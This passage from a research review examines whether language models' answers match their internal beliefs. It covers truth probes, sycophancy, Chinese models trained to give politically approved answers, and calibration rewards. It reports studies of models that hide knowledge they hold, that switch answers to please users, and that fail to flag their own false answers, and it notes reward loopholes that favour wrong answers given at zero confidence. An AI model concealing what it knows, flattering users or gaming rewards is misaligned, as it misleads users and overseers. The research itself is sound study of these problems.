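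The US government has also written rules. A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The first requires historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, objectivity and acknowledgment of uncertainty, and few developers would object to it. The second forbids slanting answers toward ideological dogmas, with diversity, equity and inclusion as the example. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to put both principles into their contracts. The order applies only to government purchases, but it could also affect chatbots sold to the public, since a company may not want to maintain a separate model for federal customers.

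### Do written rules change behavior?

A rule can affect a model through its prompt or through its training, and the evidence for prompts is mixed. Phan and colleagues tested a system prompt on even-handedness that Anthropic publishes for Claude. It raised scores for balanced rhetoric but lowered scores for helpfulness by about the same amount. Elle tried to steer reward models toward the opinions of particular groups by describing those groups in the prompt, but the effects were tiny and often in the wrong direction. The Grok episodes suggest that changing a prompt can have large effects, but nobody has published a controlled comparison.

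There is better evidence for rules applied in training. Consistency training worked, and it is in effect a written rule that a judge applies thousands of times. In the earlier experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, changing only the judge's rubric shifted the rate of inappropriate agreement by about three points.

There is less evidence about the rules that companies actually use. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that three Claude 5.5 models scored 99% on Anthropic's own even-handedness evaluation. The site, which is run by machines, tried 36 pairs of mirror-image prompts on two of the models, and a judge from another company rated 34 to 36 of the pairs even-handed. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate between about 82% and 98%. Neither test compared Claude with a version trained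 without the constitution, so neither can show whether the constitution is responsible for the scores.

Both tests also cover a small part of what users do. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and only about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information, such as where a candidate stands on an issue, and for those questions accuracy matters more than symmetry.

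The calibration rule is the most relevant to the acceptability hypothesis, but none of these evaluations tests it. Researchers could train two copies of the same model, one with the rule in the judge's instructions and one without it, and show both copies strong and weak evidence against official positions. If the rule works, the first copy should change its answer more often when the evidence is strong. If it does so equally often when the evidence is weak, it has only learned to contradict official positions.

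### Who decides what counts as true

Someone has to judge whether AI systems meet a standard of truthfulness. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues warned that political interests could capture the bodies that evaluate these systems and use them for censorship and propaganda. The capture would be hard to detect from test results, because a model trained to the captured standard would pass every official test. The American order shows how easily political aims can mix with the aim of truthfulness, since it asks for objectivity and also names one side's ideas as dogma. China has gone much further, training models to give politically approved answers.

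Companies, like governments, can control a standard. Critics writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that Anthropic overstates the legitimacy of Claude's constitution and plays down where the power to shape Claude's behavior lies. Kevin Frazier, also writing in Lawfare, is more favorable and sees the document as an invitation for the public to take part. The two views are partly compatible, since anyone can read and criticize the constitution, but Anthropic decides what it contains and how training applies it.

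Evans and colleagues' proposal limits the damage by holding AI systems responsible only for "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. Evaluators would then not rule on questions of value or open scientific disputes. A captured evaluator might still declare a dispute closed, but that would be harder to get away with if several independent bodies published their methods and test questions. Evaluators could also favor claims that later events will settle, because no official can change whether last year's inflation forecast came true. However, few political claims can be checked this way, and those that can must wait for the events.

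The danger would also exist without a public standard. Developers, raters and AI judges already decide which political answers to reward, and people outside the company usually can't see which mistakes are being rewarded.

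## Reading beliefs from a model's activations

A chatbot that gives approved answers may still compute a better estimate internally. In the shop experiment, Liang and colleagues looked for that estimate with a quiz question, but the training that changed the chatbot's sales talk could have changed its quiz answers too. A probe uses the numbers the model computes while processing a statement to estimate whether the model treats it as true, so it doesn't depend on the model's answer.

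### How to build a probe

A language model processes text through a series of layers, and each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers called its activations. Llama 3.3 70B uses 8,192 numbers per token. A truth probe combines these numbers into a single score. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) sets out a simple method that later studies use.

They started with short statements whose truth nobody disputes, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They ran each one through a Llama 2 model and recorded the activations at the end of the sentence in one of the middle layers. Then they averaged the activations for the true statements, did the same for the false ones, and took the difference:

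θ = average for true statements − average for false statements

This difference is the truth direction. To classify a new statement, the probe measures how far its activations, x, lie from the overall average along that direction:

P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ · x))

The product θ · x is the sum of each entry of θ times the matching entry of x. Suppose a model had only two activations, which averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0), so the second activation doesn't affect the result. If a new statement has activations (2.8, 5), subtracting the overall average of (2, 1) gives x = (0.8, 4). θ · x is then 1.6, and the probe gives an 83% probability that the statement is true. Many other probes use a θ fitted by logistic regression.

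The last step is to test the probe on a new topic, because a probe trained on cities may have learned something specific to geography. When probes for the two larger Llama 2 models were trained only on comparisons between numbers, they correctly classified more than 95% of statements about the meanings of Spanish words.

The truth direction θ also influences what a model writes. Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, then had the model label each statement true or false. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the most effective direction moved the model's answers 85% of the way to those it gave for true statements.

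A flexible enough probe can separate almost any two sets of points, so the probe might have created the pattern. To check this, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers. Probes of this randomized model had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58, compared with a perfect 1.0 for the trained model. The pattern therefore comes from the model's training.

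### Finding truth without labels

Labels are unreliable if the people who write them share a mistake. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, contrast-consistent search, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

The method answers each question both ways, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for each version. It subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect the last word. It then looks for a probe that minimizes the sum of two losses, where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities that each version is true:

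consistency loss = (p(yes) − (1 − p(no)))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p(yes) and p(no))²

The consistency loss pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 50% would satisfy this loss, but the confidence loss rules that out.

| p(yes) | p(no) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
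| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The method sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labeling gave the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used the correct answers.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. In one model, UnifiedQA, starting the prompt with a series of wrongly answered questions cut the accuracy of its answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. Burns and colleagues found that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the extra text may simply have confused the model, even though the gap looks like a sign that it retained knowledge its answers didn't reflect.

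### Whose belief?

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can bring both losses to zero by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, not just the true answer. For instance, both losses are zero if the probe gives 1 to the answer a scientific academy would give and 0 to the other. The proof shows only that such a probe can exist. Which probe the method finds depends on which pattern is most prominent in the activations.

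Farquhar and colleagues had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, classify film reviews as positive or negative. When they ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, the probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then attributed a random opinion to her. The probes' predictions matched Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third experiment, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism, but the prompt didn't include her answer to the final question. Nearly half the probes trained by contrast-consistent search still predicted the answer Alice would have given.

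Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probe in their second experiment may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Their broader argument doesn't depend on that experiment. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Each of these sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth, so adding more consistency requirements may not exclude them.

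Training a probe on labels can stop it from tracking Alice's opinion or the word "banana", but not from tracking common belief. In a dataset like Marks and Tegmark's, nearly everyone accepts every true statement and rejects every false one. Marks and Tegmark say that they can't distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed". Training a model to report honestly raises a similar problem, because a human simulator fits the labels as well as a direct translator.

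The confusion matters especially for acceptability tracking. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a mistaken user, while a probe of its activations yields the answer scientific bodies give. The probe may be detecting the chatbot's own estimate, or only a representation of what those bodies say. The same doubt arises when researchers probe Chinese models trained to give politically approved answers.

### Sentences with "not"

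In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early probes also failed on negated sentences. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) reported in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that this happened even when the training data included such sentences.

Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" might fail on "Paris is not in France" because it has learned to detect that the two names are closely associated, which is true of both sentences. They found that probes trained on statements together with their opposites worked better on new topics.

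Bao and colleagues attribute probe failures more to the models than to the probes. They trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions of those statements. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B but succeeded on all of them in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The researchers counted any result better than chance as a success, so success doesn't mean the probes were reliable.

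However, success with negation doesn't answer the objection about common belief. "Paris is not in France" is false and nobody believes it, so a probe that detected common belief would also handle negation correctly.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

Researchers have sometimes taken a mismatch between a probe's output and a model's answer as a sign that the model is lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) tested this interpretation in *Cognitive Dissonance* with two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. The table shows GPT-J's accuracy on three sets of questions.

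| Method | General yes-or-no questions | Science exam questions | True and false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average of both | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

If the model were concealing correct answers encoded in its activations, it would often give a confident wrong answer where the probe gave a confident correct one. This was common only for the true and false claims, where the probes also made many errors. The model's answers on those claims were no better than guessing, and Liu and colleagues think a better prompt might have changed the result.

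More often, the model was confident while the probe was unsure. Suppose a model answers "yes" to 100 questions with 90% confidence, but "yes" is right for only 45 of them. A well-calibrated probe might put the probability of "yes" at 45% each time and so answer "no", which is right 55 times. The probe would get ten more questions right than the model without having found the hidden answer to any of them.

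The probes also had an unfair advantage, because Liu and colleagues had trained them, but not the models, on labeled questions. After similar training, GPT2-XL's own answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three sets. The averages in the last row suggest that probes and answers draw on partly different information, which would be odd if the probes revealed the truth and the answers were lies. Neither model had been through preference training, so a gap between probe and answer isn't evidence of the effects of that training.

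### What Darwin's contemporaries believed

Researchers can use discredited beliefs to separate truth from what some group believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used false claims such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", which Charles Darwin would probably have accepted. For each of 15 historical characters, they compared 120 false claims the character would have believed with 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

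They trained one probe to separate ordinary true statements from false ones and another to separate the believed claims from the rejected ones. The cosine similarity of the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was −0.003. In this model, the direction for past belief seems almost unrelated to the truth direction.

However, a low cosine similarity between probes can be misleading. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well similarity between probes predicts whether one will work on another's data. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation, while a version that gives little weight to directions in which activations hardly vary explained 98%. The truth probe's scores are better evidence. Even while Llama 3.3 70B played the characters, the believed claims scored close to the rejected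 ones.

The result answers only part of the objection. The table shows how three perfect detectors would label some claims.

| Claim | Detector of truth | Detector of belief in Darwin's time | Detector of common belief today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is in Canada | False | False | False |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light waves | False | True | False |
| The Sun is yellow when viewed from space | False | – | True |

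Sturgeon and colleagues' comparison rules out the middle detector, but the other two would give the same answer about the aether, so telling them apart requires claims that people get wrong now. Popular misconceptions would distinguish truth from public opinion, but a probe that labeled them correctly might still be detecting expert opinion. To rule that out, researchers would need claims that experts of the model's time got wrong, and the model would have to have been exposed to good evidence that those experts were mistaken.

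The study is more conclusive about role-play. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 300 answers in each character's voice, and it played the characters convincingly. On a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, this training raised the score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05. When a user challenged those beliefs, the model defended them 14% of the time, compared with 65% for claims that were true both then and now. The model had mostly learned to speak like the characters without adopting their beliefs.

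### Do models have beliefs?

All this assumes that a model has something stable enough to be called a belief. In *Truth-value judgment*, Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant sentences before a statement often change a probe's output. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on bare statements transfer unevenly when the prompt asks whether each statement is correct.

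In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) study models' beliefs without using activations. They count a model as having a belief to the extent that a single number predicts how it will act. They gave nine models up to 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case, they asked 16 questions in separate prompts, such as how likely the event was, whether to act on it, and whether to accept a bet.

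They then inferred a hidden number z, between 0 and 1, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. In one version, for decisions with a stated threshold,

log-odds of acting = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of the threshold)

A bet that gains two points if an event happens and loses one if it doesn't is worth taking when the event's probability is above one in three. If α is 0 and β is 3, a model with a z of 50% takes this bet 89% of the time, and one with a z of 20% takes it 11% of the time. With a larger β, decisions follow z more strictly.

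For the most capable models, one number was enough to rank a held-out answer correctly in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons between cases, and just asking for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. Weaker models were much less coherent, and their decisions shifted when the same choice appeared as a bet instead of a probability threshold.

"Belief" is therefore a useful description of the best models, at least on these tasks, and asking them is usually a good way to measure what they believe. But a model that took every opinion from official bodies and acted on those opinions consistently would have perfectly coherent beliefs, whether or not the evidence supported them. A model's statements might also differ from its beliefs when an audience would approve of a particular answer, but none of the three tasks offered such an answer.

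A model's beliefs can also change within a conversation. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities depended on which line of reasoning they had followed. A probe applied to an isolated sentence may therefore miss what the model believes by the time it answers a user.

### Before and after training

Training can change what a model believes as well as what it says. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 synthetic documents for each false fact, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model often used these facts in related tasks, defended them in debate, and represented them much like true facts. A persuasive prompt also got the model to use the false facts, but the model often gave them up when challenged. Blatant falsehoods, such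 as a wrong law of gravity, were less stable even after training on documents.

So even a perfect reading of a model's belief wouldn't show that the belief is well founded.

Evidence on later training is less direct. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that base models and their chatbot versions have very similar truth directions. But they used simple, undisputed statements, such as which country a city is in, and raters have no reason to reward mistakes about these. They also tested instruction-tuned versions, but the training recipes for these came from different developers than those for the finished chatbots, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training.

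Ying and colleagues tested the more relevant case of sycophancy. They asked models science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a message from a user who claimed expertise, such as a PhD, and favored a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes trained on ordinary facts detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74. In the chat versions, this fell to 0.62 for the model with 70 billion parameters and 0.59 for the one with 8 billion, not far above chance.

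They conclude that post-training makes sycophantic lies look less like other falsehoods inside the model. But the switched answers may not have been lies. A stated PhD is some evidence that the user is right, and experiments by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad suggest that factual sycophancy is mostly excessive updating. If the chatbot's estimate changed along with its answer, a truth probe should not flag the new answer as false. Probes trained on the sycophantic answers did detect them almost perfectly, but they may have been detecting the changed estimate rather than a lie. Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes can miss a model that has come to endorse its own rationalizations.

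Another experiment by Sturgeon and colleagues comes closest to testing preference training. They used direct preference optimization to make models favor a historical character's answers over their own usual ones, then trained them on the character's self-descriptions. In Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the probe scores of the character's false beliefs by about 0.12, more than twice the increase from imitating the character's answers. The model defended those beliefs 62% of the time, up from 14%, and denied modern truths much more often.

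This suggests that training on preferences can change what a model treats as true, although the second stage of training may have contributed. The preferences were also those of an invented judge who always favored one worldview, and ordinary raters are far less consistent.

The training also rotated the truth direction, so that its cosine with the original was 0.40. This complicates before-and-after comparisons. An old probe may fail on the new model because the direction has moved, while a refitted probe will be fitted to whatever now separates the statements people label true from those they label false. To learn whether raters changed a model's beliefs or only its answers, researchers would need to try both kinds of probe on versions saved just before and just after the preference step. Such versions of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 are public. The test statements would have to include well-supported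 claims that raters dislike, since results on cities and Spanish words alone can't show whether training made the model represent the disliked claims as less true.

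## Chinese models trained to give politically approved answers

Researchers who study hidden knowledge usually train a model to lie, so that they know what it is hiding. Chinese chatbots were not built for this research, but Chinese law requires companies to restrict what the chatbots write about politics. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, so outsiders can examine a model that gives approved answers and look for the facts those answers leave out.

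Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*. When they asked the larger model how policies in Xinjiang had affected Uyghur traditions, it replied that the Chinese government had always protected and promoted them. Yet Qwen3 occasionally answered questions about the Uyghurs truthfully, suggesting that it had the relevant knowledge.

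### Ninety questions

GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions on 12 topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen protests, Falun Gong, Taiwan and Xi Jinping. The larger Qwen3 model answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 for falsehoods to 100 for correct facts, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, 10 for tuning their methods and 90 for the test. A question that the model always refused would average 50, while one that it answered falsely four times and correctly once would average 20. This selection favors questions that Qwen3 tends to answer falsely, so the results don't show how often it misleads people about China in general.

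The reference facts came from GPT-4.1 mini, which answered each question 20 times. Other models split these answers into separate facts, merged duplicates and checked the rest for accuracy. To be included, a fact had to appear at least three times in the 20 answers. This produced more than 1,500 facts. One is that the dissident Liu Xiaobo was a main drafter of Charter 08, which called for democratic freedoms.

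Each Qwen3 model then answered every test question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash compared each answer with the reference facts and recorded whether the answer stated, omitted or contradicted each fact. For the pooled results, a fact counted as stated if more answers stated it than contradicted it.

### What the models still knew

Casademunt and colleagues next fine-tuned both models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics. In each example, a user asks a chatbot whether its previous answer was fully honest and unbiased, and the chatbot replies truthfully, admitting any deception. The table shows the results for the reference facts over ten answers.

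| Model | Stated | Contradicted | Never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, before | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | 73.2% | 20.2% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3 32B, before | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3 32B, after | 77.3% | 16.6% | 6.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% |

The smaller model must have learned the additional facts before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning examples didn't contain them. It also can't have picked them up indirectly from a Western chatbot's writing, because a Qwen model wrote the honest replies.

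Several other elicitation methods also worked, some on much larger models. With the better of two methods, DeepSeek-R1 stated 92% of the facts, up from 26%. But no method removed every falsehood, and the fine-tuned 8B model still contradicted a fifth of the facts.

It is less clear that the fine-tuning made the models more honest. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary chat examples, also made their answers more truthful, though by less. This gain disappeared when DeepSeek rewrote Alpaca's replies. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that further training may partly undo the censorship, or that the original Alpaca replies may reflect non-Chinese values. Either way, the models already had the knowledge to answer truthfully.

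### Judging their own answers

The researchers also tested whether the models could recognize their own false answers. They measured this with balanced accuracy, which averages the share of false answers a method flags and the share of truthful ones it accepts, so guessing scores 50%.

| Who or what judged the answers | Qwen3 32B's answers | Qwen3 8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
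| The same model, told another model wrote them | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same model, asked about its own last answer | 75.3% | 34.4% |
| A probe of the model's activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

The 8B model flagged 95.5% of its false answers when they appeared to be another model's work, but only 20.5% when asked about its own last answer. A lack of knowledge can't easily explain that difference. The model's accuracy on truthful answers is less certain because it gave few of them. The researchers also left out answers on which their measures of honesty disagreed, which probably made the task easier.

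The probe results are weaker evidence than they look. Casademunt and colleagues trained the probes on true sentences, each preceded by an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate, so the probes learned to tell the instructions apart, not to tell true sentences from false ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the probes' AUROC was 0.61 for the larger model and 0.53 for the smaller, where 0.5 is chance. Because the probes detect censored answers but are poor at detecting common misconceptions, they may be responding to a deceptive role or an official tone.

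### Whose facts?

American models wrote and checked the reference facts. Many are matters of public record, but some are interpretations, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation into a 2019 incident in a Hong Kong metro station "further entrenched public suspicion". A model that replaced Beijing's account with the one in Western newspapers would score as more honest, whether or not it had weighed any evidence.

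The earlier doubt about probes applies here too, since a model may represent both the official and the foreign account without believing either. The self-classification results are somewhat stronger evidence of belief, because a model judging factual accuracy mostly agrees with the foreign account. To show that it believes that account, researchers would need to check whether it relies on the same facts across many kinds of decision.

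The knowledge is also easier to find on some questions than on others. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compared the probabilities that an 8-billion-parameter model gave to true and false statements. The model gave a much higher probability to the statement that the government had sent troops against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square than to a false alternative. But it gave a higher probability to a falsehood than to the statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. Someone who treated token probabilities as beliefs would conclude that the model had learned the first fact but not the second.

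### Comparisons with other models

Independent studies confirm that many Chinese models treat these topics differently. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 political questions, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused 10% to 60% of the time, while the other five refused less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described the Nobel Peace Prize winner Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

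The gap was much smaller on less sensitive political topics, so general differences in skill or caution can't fully explain it. Pan and Xu still warn that their comparison can't establish that regulation causes the gap.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, ran a more controlled experiment. They asked models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities and changed only the names of the cities and the government. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the activity was in China than when it was in another country or an invented place. They were also more likely to refuse to help organize people than to help express an opinion, even when the organizing supported the government. This matches research on Chinese internet censorship, which finds that censors target collective action more than criticism.

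The experiment held the request fixed while changing its political sensitivity, much as a test of acceptability tracking should, but it measured willingness to help rather than confidence in a factual claim. Liu and colleagues found a larger gap between Chinese and American models on political requests than on other harmful ones, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when they left out two of the American models.

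Refusals are also becoming a poorer measure of censorship. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, tested several generations of Qwen models on 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen3 8B refused 25% of them, while two Qwen3.5 models released ten months later refused none. But the newer models scored 5.00 on a five-point scale of how closely the answers followed the Communist Party's line, up from 4.83. An AI judge gave these ratings, and such judges were unreliable on fine political distinctions. If the ratings are roughly right, the newer models had moved from withholding an answer to asserting the approved one, which is closer to what the acceptability hypothesis predicts.

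A model's answers can depend on the language of the question. GLM-Z1, from the Chinese company Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 of Frank's sensitive questions in English. In Chinese, it refused some of them and often slanted its other answers toward the Party's view. The model may have learned what a Chinese audience is allowed to read, or it may be drawing on Chinese texts that contain the official account.

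Not all Chinese models behave this way. Frank screened 46 models on sensitive questions about China and matching questions about other places, such as Tiananmen and the 1970 shootings at Kent State University in Ohio. Of the 38 models with usable results, only four had a censorship rate more than 20 percentage points higher for the Chinese topics than for the matching topics, and one of those was Amazon's Nova. In separate tests, the Chinese model Yi 1.5 recognized the sensitive topics but almost never refused to discuss them.

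*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examined 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia. It found some censorship in all three groups, mostly tailored to each developer's domestic audience.

### Which training stage is responsible

Chinese rules apply to several stages of a chatbot's development. Regulations from 2023 require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and pass a security assessment before public release, whereas the American order on neutral AI covers only government purchases. The draft Chinese standard translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* covers data for both initial training and fine-tuning, and treats criticism of Communist Party rule as a safety problem. According to ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots*, developers fine-tune their models to pass registration and probably add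 keyword filters.

Filters can't explain the results for Qwen3, because researchers ran the published weights themselves. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 also censors political answers when people run it on their own computers, and that other models can acquire the behavior by training on its output. But the transfer is incomplete. Casademunt and colleagues excluded a Llama model trained on R1's output because it produced far fewer falsehoods than R1.

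Initial training probably contributes to these answers. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing when questioned in Chinese than in English. Neither model comes from a Chinese developer, so the difference more likely reflects the Chinese text they learned from than instructions from Beijing.

The best evidence that later training matters comes from *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* by Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026). They trained a reference model to reproduce a chatbot's activations on ordinary prompts, then looked for other prompts on which the two differed. When they compared Qwen2.5's base and chat versions this way, politically sensitive questions about China stood out. The same comparison for Llama 2 showed no such difference.

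The signal was modest for Qwen2.5 and weaker for a DeepSeek model, and Haselhorst and colleagues stress that it can't show intent. It also can't separate instruction tuning from preference training. A developer could install the behavior during instruction tuning, by writing approved answers for the model to imitate, or during preference training, by telling judges to prefer them. None of these studies compares a Chinese model just before and after preference training.

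### Why ordinary approval may work differently

The Qwen3 results show that training can make a model's answers differ from the information it has learned. The mathematics of preference training described earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose a model initially gives the true account of an event in 90% of its answers and the official account in 10%. If judges prefer the official account 95% of the time, its reward is about 3 higher than the true account's, and an optimization strength of 2 raises its share of answers to about 98%. The model still gives the true account in the other 2%, so about a fifth of ten-answer samples would include it at least once. The calculation is idealized, and developers may not have used preference training for this purpose, but it is consistent with Qwen3's occasional truthful answers.

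A developer facing a legal requirement can make sure that every example on a topic favors the same answer. Ordinary raters are much less consistent. The reward lead of 0.5 from the earlier examples would raise the official account's share from 10% to only 23%.

Censorship is also tied to recognizable topics, so a model can learn to use an official script whenever Tiananmen comes up without changing how it answers anything else. Training on ordinary rater approval isn't limited to particular topics. It might similarly teach a model to say something different from what it knows on issues where raters share a strong opinion, or it might make the model a little more agreeable and confident about everything.

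The largest difference may be in what the model learned before anyone judged its answers. Qwen3 evidently learned from foreign text containing many accurate accounts of Tiananmen, so its developers had facts to suppress. When raters hold a popular misconception, the people who wrote the training text often held it too, so a model that repeats the mistake may not have learned a more accurate answer.

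## Rewards tied to outcomes and to other models' answers

If a model has learned a popular misconception from its training text, drawing out what it knows won't correct it. Developers would need a reward that favors the correct answer even when judges prefer the popular one. For some questions, the reward can come from an outcome, such as the solution to an equation or the result of an election. For others, researchers have tried to derive it from other models' answers or from many answers by the same model.

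### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a model states a probability q that a claim is true. The Brier loss is the squared error that a Brier score averages, (q − outcome)², with the outcome again 1 or 0. If the claim really has probability p, the expected loss is

p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q² = p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model outputs the real probability, which makes this a proper scoring rule. Absolute error, the distance between q and the outcome, lacks this property. The table shows both losses for a claim that is 70% likely.

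| Stated probability | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A model trained on absolute error would learn to exaggerate, while one trained on Brier loss would learn to say 70%.

A proper scoring rule helps only if something other than approval determines the outcome. Suppose 95% of raters approve of the same claim. If developers scored the model's probability against the raters' verdicts, the model would score best by reporting 95%, and the rule would efficiently train it to track acceptability.

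### Adding calibration to correctness

Rewarding a model only for correct answers tends to make it overconfident. To prevent this, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers and states its confidence q, then receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. A wrong answer at 10% confidence costs only 0.01.

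If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². The model maximizes this by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating p as its confidence. Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier loss alone, a model could give an answer it knew to be wrong, state 0% confidence and incur no loss. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) warns of this incentive and derives conditions for rewards that avoid it.

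Not every proper scoring rule works in this formula. If the logarithmic loss replaced the Brier loss, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. An answer certain to be wrong, given with 0% confidence, would earn 0, so training would favor the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unrelated datasets.

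| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, unrelated sets | ECE, unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the error was 10 points with calibration rewards and 26 with the correctness reward alone. AUROC also rose, which means the model's confidence had begun to separate right answers from wrong ones. The earlier corrections that used judges' preferences as a stand-in for correctness had barely changed AUROC.

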